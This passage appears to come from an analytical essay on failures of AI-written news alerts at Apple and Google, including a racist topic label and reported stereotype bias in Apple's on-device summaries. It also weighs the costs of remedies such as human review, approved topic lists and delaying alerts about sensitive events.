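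Summaries could still have other faults even if fewer headlines were false. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports tests of Apple's model on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, and 72% of those connections followed a stereotype. AppleInsider points out that the researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous texts and used developer tools, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

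Apple handled the repair more openly than Google did. Users could see that Apple had removed the feature and, when it returned, could see some of what had changed. But Apple's labels and warnings would not have helped with a slur, because they are meant to make readers doubt a summary, and readers would have doubted the BAFTA alert without them.

### Remedies and their costs

A person reading every alert would very probably have stopped this one. Willison argues that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. The case for review is strongest for AI-written text, because a word list cannot be used to check whether a sentence is true. The AI-written headlines in Google's Discover feed need an editor for the same reason. Landymore notes that, a month before the BAFTA alert, the feed was replacing publishers' headlines with sensational ones written by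 AI.

The amount of work for human reviewers depends on how many different alerts there are. If a service wrote 10,000 a day and a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each, the work would take about 56 hours, or a full working day for seven people. Night shifts and other languages would multiply that, and every alert would be delayed while it waited for review. Reviewers also get tired and miss things. The BBC had people in a truck and a two-hour delay, and it still broadcast the slur. However, a slur spelled out on a screen is much easier to catch than one shouted from 40 rows back, so the BBC's failure is only weak evidence that reviewers would miss a slur in an alert.

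A fixed list of permitted topic names would need much less labour, because people would approve each name once and the software could reuse it in any alert. At ten seconds a name, one person could review 100,000 names in about seven weeks. Google could not review all five billion entities it knows about, which would take one person more than 1,500 years without a break. But alerts about popular news probably need only a tiny fraction of them, and an alert with no approved topic could show only its headline.

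The list would always be a little out of date, because someone who became famous overnight would have no label until an employee added the name. Obscure subjects might never get one. A list also can't account for how a name fits a story. "Gorillas" is a good topic label for an article about a zoo, but it is racist abuse under an article about a Black footballer. Kayser-Bril reports that after the Photos scandal, Google stopped the software from using the "gorilla" label at all, even for actual gorillas. That was a real loss for a service meant to recognise what is in a picture, whereas a reader who doesn't see a topic label loses only a link.

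The last option is to hold automatic alerts about sensitive events until a person approves them. The shout had been news since Sunday evening, so an hour's delay on Monday morning would have done readers almost no harm. A delay would do far more harm during a flood or a shooting, which are also sensitive events. Software would have to decide which stories to hold, and it could miss some. A rule that held every story about racism would also regularly delay that news for the people most affected by it.

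Google could avoid the delay by sending the publisher's headline at once and dropping any text its own software had added. For topic labels, the best approach is probably a list of approved names, with that stricter rule for sensitive stories and a word check on the finished line in case the list fails. Human reviewers could then focus on new names and on sentences written by a language model. Until such a system was ready, Google could have switched off the "See more on" line, as Apple switched off its summaries, and users would still have received the news.
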